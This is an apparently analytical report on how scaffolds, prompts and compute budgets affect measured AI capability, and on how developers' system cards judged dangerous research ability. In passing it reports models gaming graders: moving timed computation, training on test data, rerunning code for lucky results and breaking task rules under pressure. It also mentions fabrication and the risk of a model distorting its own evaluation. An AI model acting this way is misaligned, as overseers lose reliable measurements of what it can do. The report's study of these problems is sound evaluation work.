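One task is too little evidence to apply that factor to research in general. Both figures are also noisy, because each is the best of a batch of attempts (Anthropic normally makes 30). Opus 4.5 had reached 252-fold in the standard scaffold, more than the newer Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic plotted the full spread of results only for the standard scaffold, so luck may account for some of the 427-fold result. But that result is still 1.7 times Opus 4.5's, and noise as large as the difference between the two models would not by itself explain the gap.

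### A scaffold that forgets

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, provides an even clearer example. The agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the model in two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in the other, on the same games.

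The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard scaffold, which is deliberately minimal and identical for all developers' models. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter scaffold also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and, in long games, condenses the history (compaction) so that the model can keep working from it. The difference holds at every reasoning setting.

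| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level.

OpenAI had explained the mechanism two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, could barely play the benchmark's games. They found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. When the engineers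 kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, but its account fits the results that ARC Prize later measured for Astra. The higher score required no new skill, because OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and already runs its own products that way. The plain scaffold had removed that reasoning from view. This is a good example of a test that understates a model, and careful testers can fix the problem as soon as they notice it.

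ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard scaffold compares models on equal terms, while the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapter score is the better guide to an elicitation gap, since the developer's own staff will use those features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own, mixed the two by comparing Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. With the Standard scaffold for both models, the improvement was smaller, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

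Strands Agents' developers make the more extreme claim that their open-source scaffold took Claude Opus 5 to 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, against an official score of 30.16%. Their figure deserves less weight than the foundation's runs because it describes their own product. Extra scaffolding also doesn't help every model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes a contest entry built on a template for GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker open model. The entry's top-scoring run had all the extra scaffolding switched off. One entry proves little, but the result fits Goemans and colleagues' argument that weaker models can't make good use of complex scaffolds.

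### Agents built for research tasks

CORE-Bench is closer to AI research than puzzle games are, since at its hardest level an agent has to reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. A group at Princeton tested Claude Opus 4.5 on it in November 2025 with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, who was not part of the group, then submitted a scaffold based on Claude Code that did drastically better (Kapoor, 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*). The group spent three days checking his results and declared the benchmark solved. Some of the improvement came from correcting grading errors rather than from the change of scaffold.

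With the same model but on other tasks, Claude Code only tied with METR's simple loop, whereas here it easily beat CORE-Agent. One likely reason for the different results is that it was compared with a different scaffold, so a large gain may reflect the weakness of the old scaffold as much as the strength of the new one. The model still mattered a great deal. On the leaderboard's page for *Claude Code*, accuracy ranges from 42% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 78% for Opus 4.5.

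Many groups compare research agents on MLE-bench, which consists of 75 past machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. They usually measure the share of contests in which an agent's entry would have won a medal. *Pro² Agent* (2026) lists results for two agents that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, for 12 hours per contest. ML-Master won medals in 29.3% of the contests and InternAgent in 36.4%. But each team ran its agent under its own conditions, and in another set of leaderboard results, reprinted in *MARS* (2026), the same two agents with the same model tied at 24.4%.

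*MARS* also tested AIDE, an older agent that alternates between improving its best program so far and repairing failed ones, with two generations of Google's Gemini. The newer model hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro won medals in 15.6% of contests and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 17.8%, and the newer model produced a valid entry less often, in 56% of attempts compared with 69%. Newer scaffolds on the leaderboard scored about twice as high, reaching 33.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 40.0% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The leaderboard teams had their own set-ups, so the scaffold does not explain all of that difference. If it explains most of it, testing both models with AIDE would have understated the gain from the newer one, showing about 2 points instead of the 7 or so seen with newer scaffolds.

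Designers of AI research agents put much of their effort into search, the rule that decides which idea to try next. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) isolated search in an unusually well-controlled experiment. It gave six research agents the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor and software for running experiments. In each run, an agent had 100 experiments to improve an existing method on one of 18 machine-learning problems, in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. Each agent attempted each problem three times, for a total of 324 runs. The agents saw only validation results while they worked, and the final score came from a separate test set.

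Zou and colleagues measured improvement as a share of a score's full range, so raising accuracy from 60% to 79%, for example, is an improvement of 0.19. The best agent, the AI Scientist v2, uses a four-stage tree search with a written journal and averaged an improvement of 0.193. The simplest agent, Autoresearch, averaged 0.192. It makes a change, keeps it if the validation score goes up and discards it otherwise. The other four agents did clearly worse, and one with a theoretically more principled form of tree search came last.

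A simple loop did best on problems where small changes to the code often helped. It got stuck on problems where most changes failed, and broader searches tended to do better there. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts with the simple loop and broadens its search when progress stalls. It beat all six of the others, but they designed it after seeing those results, so its lead still needs to be confirmed on new problems.

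This agrees with earlier research on MLE-bench that *ScienceFlow* (2026) summarizes, in which advanced search methods added only marginal benefit as long as the agent had AIDE's basic moves. Elaborate search alone therefore seems to be a poor explanation for large elicitation gaps. But FML-bench leaves other explanations open, such as better tools. Its shared editor makes a single model call for each change, with no tools or compiler feedback, so the comparison could not measure any advantage an agent had from better tools.

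### Prompts

Most of these experiments changed prompts and software together. Anthropic reports one test that changed only the prompt, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. It added instructions for Opus 4.6 to use its tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times, to write its own tests before starting, and to look for the root cause of a fault instead of patching the symptoms. The score rose from 80.8% to 81.4%, or about three more problems solved.

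That is far less than the gains Davidson and colleagues found for step-by-step prompting in 2023, probably because a 2026 coding model usually explores the code and writes tests anyway. The test covers only one benchmark, however, and the model could already solve four-fifths of it.

A bad prompt or scaffold can still make an agent perform worse. In 2024 METR also tried AutoGPT, a popular open-source agent, and a ready-made version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold with the same model. METR took this as a sign that slightly different prompting or scaffolding can easily weaken an agent by accident. Claude Code's instructions to keep to-do lists may also have hurt Opus 4.5's performance in 2026, if they encouraged it to finish a plan that had already failed.

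An expert who writes a prompt for one particular problem, explaining which approaches have failed and where to look next, is supplying part of the solution. Such prompts can improve the results a great deal, but some of the credit belongs to the expert. In the notation of the last section, a model that needs such prompts has not taken over all the work it appears to do, so *s* is smaller than it looks.

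### Which tasks gain

The results differ partly because the same feature can help a great deal or not at all, depending on what the old scaffold lacked. Keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long histories greatly improved the ARC-AGI-3 scores because the Standard scaffold did neither. When METR tried a simple scaffold with automatic compaction on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, preliminary results suggested that it would do worse than METR's main scaffold, on which METR had spent far more time.

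How much a scaffold helps also depends on whether a computer can score the work in progress. In the kernel test, an agent can time each version of its program and keep the fastest, so a scaffold that runs hundreds of these trials will usually find a faster program than one that runs a few. Without a score, the model has to judge its own attempts, and extra attempts help only to the extent that it judges them well.

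At least in 2024, METR's tasks gave scaffolds little chance to use feedback on their answers. METR wanted to include stronger published agents, but designs such as Reflexion and Language Agent Tree Search assume that an agent can submit several answers and learn how each one scored, which METR's tasks did not allow. METR's later suite includes RE-Bench, where agents can check their scores as they work. But RE-Bench has only seven tasks, so a scaffold that helped a lot with optimization problems and not at all elsewhere could leave the suite's overall time horizon almost unchanged.

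The measured effect of a scaffold also depends on how the test is scored. Anthropic reported the score of the best kernel from a batch of attempts, on a scale with no upper limit, while METR's horizon depends on how often an agent succeeds across many tasks. A scaffold that made a model less consistent but occasionally produced outstanding results would look much better on the first measure than on the second. The best attempt is what matters in optimization work, because a company needs to find a fast kernel only once. Consistency matters more in a long project where each step relies on the one before.

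Automatic scoring can also produce false gains. On a test of training speed, Mythos Preview moved the calculation out of the part of the program that the grader timed. On a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded such runs and had people check the best remaining ones. In everyday use, the same model finished an optimization job by running about 160 more experiments. Most of them reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, and the model recorded an outlier as a new best. A scaffold that encourages more attempts creates more opportunities for cheating and luck, so testers have to check a high score from a new scaffold before counting it as evidence of hidden ability.

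Models can now do some of the work of building better scaffolds, and the results can be scored automatically. In one of Anthropic's research tests, a model writes a scaffold to make Claude Haiku 3, a much weaker model, better at a text-based task. The best attempt by Opus 4.6 scored 0.975, above the 0.9 that Anthropic equates with about eight hours of expert work. A developer could use the same method to improve the scaffolds around its newest model, which would make its release tests go out of date sooner.

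In plenty of AI research, as in the kernel test, the aim is to improve a number that a computer can measure within minutes. For that work, results from a standard scaffold probably understate what the developer's own engineers will get from the model. There is much weaker evidence that this also holds for choosing research questions or judging whether a surprising result is real. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview often stated things it had not checked and made choices that a human researcher would not make, and Anthropic did not believe that better elicitation would generally fix this. It based that belief on the judgment of people who had worked on such problems for months rather than on an experiment.

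Large gains on measurable work may therefore speed up a whole project only slightly. Suppose a model does the more measurable half of the work at 5 times human speed, and a better scaffold raises this to 10 times. By the formula from the last section, the project's speed-up rises only from 1.7 to 1.8 times. A scaffold that let the model reliably take over the less measurable half would have a much greater effect, but none of these experiments tested one.

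## Experiments with more inference compute

Even with the weights and scaffold fixed, testers have to decide how much compute the model may use on each task. Developers often offer an effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before acting. Testers can also raise the token limit so an agent can try more approaches and fix more mistakes. They can give the model the same task many times and keep the best result, or run several agents in parallel, either separately or on parts of one problem.

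The effort setting alone can affect a model's score as much as the scaffold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives scores of 55.1%, 61.1% and 65.4% at three increasing effort settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks. This gain of 10 points compares with 7 points from moving GPT-5.2-Codex into OpenAI's own scaffold on the same benchmark. Extra reasoning helped older models much less. Goemans and colleagues attribute the larger benefit in newer models to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

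### Repeated attempts

Let *p* be the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 5% and *k* = 50, all the attempts fail with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%, so at least one succeeds about 92% of the time. Fourteen attempts are enough to raise the chance of at least one success above 50%. A task that a model solves one time in twenty is well beyond its 50% time horizon, but a team that can run fourteen attempts may still get a solution.

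The team also has to find the successful attempt among the failures. That is easy if a computer can time a kernel or check a formal proof. But if the only check available passes every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones, fifty attempts at *p* = 5% will produce, on average, 2.5 correct answers and 4.75 wrong answers that pass. A team that picks one of these at random will be right only about a third of the time. With no check, it will be right 5% of the time, however many attempts it makes.

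In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated an extreme case of selection, using a hypothetical composite agent that did as well on each task as the best of all the agents METR had tested. The composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR did not think anyone could build an agent with a horizon close to 10 hours if it had only one attempt per task, because METR had picked the luckiest agent for each task after seeing the results.

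*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports an AISI experiment that measured how much it helps a model to know which of its answers are right. Six models could submit answers repeatedly. Depending on the condition, they were told either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmission added 25 points with feedback on correctness and 9 points without it. Even the 9 points overstate the gain, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

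Attempts are also rarely independent. If a model always solves 5% of the problems in a set and never solves the others, its success rate is 5% whether it gets one attempt at each problem or fifty. GPT-5 Pro came fairly close to this in an early test on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, one in OpenAI's web app and one in Epoch's scaffold. Together the two runs solved eight different problems, compared with the roughly eleven expected if every problem had been equally hard and the runs independent.

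Separate attempts also use up tokens that could have gone into one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs using the same total number of tokens, and counted the ten as a success if any succeeded. Splitting the tokens added 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 3 on each of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, so testers who rely on many short attempts may underestimate the strongest models' abilities the most.

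### How scores change with the token budget

To see whether a larger token budget would have helped, testers often use finished runs to plot how many had succeeded by each token count. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the test may have stopped too soon.

In METR's tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's performance rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. METR set the limit as high as 32 million partly because OpenAI's interface made METR's scaffold use more tokens per action. METR also raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million because its performance had not clearly levelled off, but in preliminary results the model's time horizon barely changed.

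AISI found much larger gains in cybersecurity. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the best models' time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to about 14. That sevenfold increase is about as large as METR's margin between the horizon it measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 20 hours. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes earlier work with the security company Irregular, in which each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In the same work, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve an additional 8% or so of the tasks.

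McFadyen and colleagues studied other fields with a single simple scaffold. They compared the largest inference budget that published tests usually allow with an even larger one. The table shows the average gains across six models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
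| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because the budget grew by only about a third. If the score kept rising at the same rate per doubling, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, not far below the gain on FrontierMath. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. But on HealthBench, every model levelled off under this set-up. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models levelled off and others were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

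The curves probably differ because the tasks differ in length. AISI compared the time each task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. By the same relationship, a week of work would take billions. A limit of a few million tokens therefore cuts off long tasks but hardly affects short ones. For example, AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

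This may explain METR's flat curves, since few of its tasks take a person more than a day. If so, METR's result shows that 5 million tokens are enough for most of its tasks, and is little evidence about month-long research projects. But METR's models may also have reached the limit of what they could do in that scaffold. In most failed runs on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues stopped the model long before it ran out of tokens, because it kept submitting much the same answer. More tokens would probably not have helped those runs unless something made the model try a new approach.

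Newer models make better use of large token budgets. AISI found that the frontier trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper when it allowed models 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. A developer that uses the same budget for every model to keep scores comparable will therefore underestimate how fast its models are improving.

Inference compute can also substitute for training compute, though inefficiently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, estimates that matching a model trained with 10 times as much compute takes roughly 25 times as much inference compute. At that ratio, AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would be equivalent to about 8 times as much training compute, or nearly a year of progress in Anthropic's example of a normal year. However, the ratio varies between tasks, and MIRI's *Inference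 Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that scores level off past a certain number of tokens for models from every period it covers.

### Sixty-eight open problems

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a test made up of 68 unsolved conjectures associated with Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose conjectures interesting enough that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so a successful proof can be recognized automatically. However, a model that finds a correct argument can still fail to write it in Lean.

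Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports a test in which five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures.

| Conjecture (number in Bloom's catalogue) | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
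|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The number of solved conjectures rose from two to five, but compute for all the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Each conjecture solved in the original run cost about $10,000. The three additional ones cost roughly $67,000 each, if the larger sum includes the original run.

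These attempts were far from independent. Fourteen of the 192 attempts in the table succeeded, on five conjectures. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the successes would have been spread over about 13 conjectures. Repeating attempts seems to have helped little on the conjectures that were out of reach. Every success on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so longer attempts probably mattered more than repetition.

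An accidental overspend supports this. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. In one of them, Astra disproved conjecture 1, which Erdős had posed in 1931, at a cost of $405. Epoch did not count this solution towards the official score, but it came from the same run and the same agent as the other two. Less than doubling the budget per attempt was therefore enough to raise the number of solved conjectures from two to three.

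The remaining extra attempts are weaker evidence about the effect of compute alone, because Epoch changed the agent as well as the budget and tried some conjectures more often than others. They also provide little evidence of how well a model does when mathematicians guide it towards a promising approach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of solutions, shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29. Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released. OpenAI used a different, unreleased model, so those solutions don't show how much more anyone could have got from Astra.

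### Research agents with more time

In 2024, METR introduced RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and used it to compare AI agents with human experts at several time budgets. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. The agents of that time gained less from extra time than the experts did.

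Agents in 2026 can do useful work for much longer. On MLE-bench, which consists of 75 past machine-learning contests, *Pro² Agent* won medals in 70.7% of the contests with 24 hours per contest and 76.0% with 48 hours. The difference is four contests, and each time limit was tested in a single run, so luck could explain much of it. *ScienceFlow* describes an agent that was still reaching medal quality on additional contests after four hours.

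*Pro² Agent* made a better-controlled comparison on 22 of the contests, measuring how results improved over an agent's first few solutions. A plain coding agent reached medal quality in 12% of the contests with its first solution and in 30% within its first five. A second agent, which used the same models but began by diagnosing what made each problem hard, went from 58% to 67%. The second agent's lead on the first solution was much larger than either agent's gain from four more tries, although the plain agent gained more from them.

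The agent's knowledge of its budget can change the result too. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested a machine-learning agent called Malena under several time limits, with almost identical prompts. Its best results improved steadily as the limit increased. But after the same number of hours, runs with different limits had reached quite different scores, apparently because the agent explored more when it expected to have more time. A curve drawn from one long run may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agent would perform with a shorter deadline. The reported gains are also upper bounds, because the researchers picked the best solution using the final scores, which a real team wouldn't have when choosing.

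In AI research, tokens cover only the agent's thinking and coding. The experiments need separate computing power, and more of it does not reliably help. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, runs that used more of their computing budget for experiments scored higher even when the agent and the model were the same (a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs). Part of the correlation may arise because an agent whose search is going well has reason to continue.

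*RSI Arena* (2026) found no such benefit when it compared ten different agents, each with up to 1,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) to train a language model. The correlation between the GPU-hours an agent used and people's ratings of the resulting model was −0.21. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those from two agents that had used about 1,000 each. The comparison included only ten agents, all built on different models, so it can't show what extra computing power would do for any one of them. It does show that a large budget can't make up for poor choices about which experiments to run.

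The evidence that a bigger budget would help is weakest for open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent had 120 hours to write a paper on giving language models particular personas. It used just over a third of its tokens. At the deadline it judged its paper to be below the standard for acceptance, and the researchers gave it another 24 hours. As a last attempt, it ran a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. This is one run on one question, but the agent lacked a good enough idea rather than tokens, and no automatic check could have shown which idea to pursue.

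The effect of budgets is often hard to see in published comparisons. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a new agent may beat an older one only because it made more attempts or more model calls. It adds that developers rarely state both budgets.

### What testers and developers can spend

Test budgets have grown but are still small compared with the cost of a serious research project. The budgets below are for a single attempt.

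| Test | Budget |
|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 32 million tokens |
| AISI, cyber tasks | 50 million tokens |
| Epoch AI, Erdős conjectures | $300 and 72 hours |
| *RSI Arena* | 1,000 GPU-hours |

Two other recent tests allow comparable amounts of compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives agents 100 million tokens per task, and its tasks include machine-learning research problems. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well a model chooses experiments, allows 40 GPU-hours on a single chip over five days.

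AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. Large token counts cost less than one might expect, partly because they include text that the agent rereads at every step. A full evaluation is expensive mainly because it needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

If a better training method were worth $1 million to a developer, it could spend the whole sum on that one problem, which would pay for about 3,300 attempts at Epoch's spending limit per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success and the developer could recognize a good result, the chance of at least one success would be about 96%. A tester who made five attempts would almost certainly see none. Epoch's 172 failures are a reason not to take the 96% literally, and each attempt at a training method would also need chips for experiments. Still, a score of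 zero after a few attempts is weak evidence about what a developer could achieve on the problem it cares about most.

How much developers spend is mostly unknown. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the most impressive mathematical results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they got them. These companies may have spent less than outsiders would, since they don't have to pay the list price to run their own models.

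As token prices fall, a token budget that was reasonable on the day of the test becomes too small. AISI found that success rises by a fixed number of points with each doubling of tokens. If that pattern holds, each halving of the price would raise the success rate achievable for the same money by that number of points, with no change to the model. Prices would have to fall by a factor of 20 for the money that once bought 2.5 million tokens to buy 50 million. That would take a little over four years if prices halved every year, and about 16 months if they fell tenfold every year. A tester who expects a model to stay in use for two years could therefore base the token budget on the prices expected at the end of that period.

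Prices per token don't always fall from one model to the next. Epoch found that Astra cost twice as much as its predecessor. Prices also matter less for AI research than for misuse by people with little money, because the developer can already afford the large inference budget at the time of the test, at least for its most important problems. Lower prices would let it use as much compute on ordinary problems.

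## What developers' release reports say about how thoroughly they tested

Outsiders can learn how much effort went into a pre-release test only from the developer or from testers the developer has given access. Most of what outsiders know comes from system cards, the reports developers publish alongside new models.

In an October 2024 review of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N. Both techniques were well known by then and took few resources to apply. Davidson and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that chain-of-thought prompting improved results on many benchmarks as much as increasing training compute more than 9 times, so leaving it out could have lowered scores a great deal. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, but it did not publish scores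 with and without the missing techniques to support this. It said it was now tracking such gaps systematically.

In the same review, Anthropic reported that it finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that its teams used the delay to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months so that testers would not have to rush. The extra time should make each test better, but it also gives engineers longer to improve their tools between tests.

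### How judgment replaced test scores

Until late 2025, Anthropic could rule out dangerous research ability with automated tests. Its threshold was then the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, and the tests covered small pieces of that job, so a model that failed them could not do the job. Anthropic could no longer make this argument once Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, passed most of the tests.

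The table shows three models' scores on five of the tests, with Anthropic's thresholds and its estimates of how much expert work each threshold represents. The scores for Opus 4.6 include later corrections.

| Test | Threshold | Expert work | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 4–8 hours | 16.5 | 34 | 51.9 |
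| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Forecasting time series (error, lower is better) | 5.3 | 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% | 40 hours | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| A set of small research tasks | 0.6 | not given | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the model had "just barely reached" its thresholds. That was true of the small research tasks, but on the training test the model reached four times the threshold. Its failure on both 40-hour tests was better evidence of its limits. Even those tests represent only a week of work, though, and a junior researcher has to manage much longer projects.

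Anthropic supplemented its automated tests of Opus 4.5 with a staff survey and employees' impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks. It expected the model to lose coherence over several weeks and to communicate and collaborate worse than a junior researcher would. Both expectations were plausible, but the automated tests didn't measure either weakness. Anthropic also thought models with highly effective scaffolding "may not be very far away" from the threshold.

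Anthropic strengthened this to "may be close" in the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, citing the kernel result from its experimental scaffold. Some employees thought that Opus 4.6 would be close with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools. The company said that its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence and that it would probably drop them. It still determined that the model was below the threshold, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's risk estimate depended on the same survey, because the company inferred low risk from the judgment that its models could not easily replace entry-level researchers.

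Anthropic called this case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said the distance to the threshold was unclear. This is a serious problem for any safety margin, because once a model has passed nearly every test, its scores no longer show how much more it could do with better elicitation.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic did not use the task scores to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview had reached its threshold. By then the threshold was a doubling of the pace of AI progress, or a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff. Anthropic said it placed the model below the threshold mainly because employees had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. They had been using an early version since February 24, more than five weeks before the system card came out. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge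 of the policy, made the judgment after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment.

Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to illustrate that basis. In one, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting some programming techniques to a different kind of chip and found four factual errors, some after asking the model to check its work. In another, the model gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how a piece of software behaved, when a single test call would have settled the question. Anthropic found the examples by searching employees' reports of problems, so they show the kinds of mistakes the model made but not how often it made them. They are also weak evidence of how the model would perform with a better scaffold, which might have run the test call before answering.

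METR had objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers. In the same system card, Anthropic says Mythos Preview is unlikely to do this through a few narrow abilities. It argues that so much talent and compute already go into improving models that the abilities would have to be extreme, and that employees would notice them. This argument is reasonable for realized speed-up but less convincing for potential speed-up, since employees cannot notice the benefit of a way of working that nobody has tried.

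Anthropic also found that its models' capabilities had improved faster with Mythos Preview than the earlier trend, but it attributed this to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It was less confident in its overall conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and called evidence from trends "highly noisy and backward-looking". The trend also would not show an elicitation gap if testers had underestimated every model by a similar proportion.

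Anthropic continued to compare its models with human staff in later determinations. For Opus 4.8, it again published examples of the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers, including fabrication and ignored corrections. In June, it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below the level of its human engineers and on the expected trend, and reported that METR's external testing was consistent with this. In July, it judged the research abilities of Claude Opus 5 to be comparable to those of Mythos 5, not close to those of its researchers, and below the threshold for acceleration. Comparing a model with an earlier one is quick and often sensible, but if testers underestimated Mythos 5, judging Opus 5 by that comparison repeats their mistake.

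Automated tests have stopped being informative in other fields too. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the problems in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when Anthropic gave it 30 attempts at each. A test of automated influence campaigns also appeared saturated when Anthropic ran it on Claude Mythos 5.1.

### What the system cards disclose about effort

Anthropic's tests have some features that should raise scores. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested several snapshots from different stages of training, including versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse requests. Its final assessment used the scores from all of them. Testers gave the model tools, studied its failures, rewrote their prompts, and tried self-reflection and external memory. Anthropic's description does not include the token budget or the time engineers spent on the prompts and scaffolds, so a reader can't judge how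 much effort went into the tests.

Pushing a model harder during testing can also produce false results. For the kernel test, Anthropic used a scaffold that repeatedly prompted the model about whether it could do anything more. On two restricted versions of the task, this often led the model to break the rules, and the grader accepted the results. Anthropic concluded that the scores partly measured the model's willingness to violate instructions and stopped relying on those two versions.

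While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to a context of 200,000 tokens even if they could handle a million. The context is the text a model can take into account at once, so the limit could have hurt performance on long tasks. The company reran the tests on Opus 4.6, which it had already released, and said the new scores did not change its earlier determinations. It also disclosed that it had discovered oversights late in the process that put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. It was not confident it had found all such problems.

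The system card for Opus 4.6 reports that Anthropic's staff, under time pressure, used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems. A model with hidden goals could use such access to distort the measurement of its own abilities. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had coherent, dangerous goals. But it warned that, as schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Such a change could accidentally lower a model's scores.

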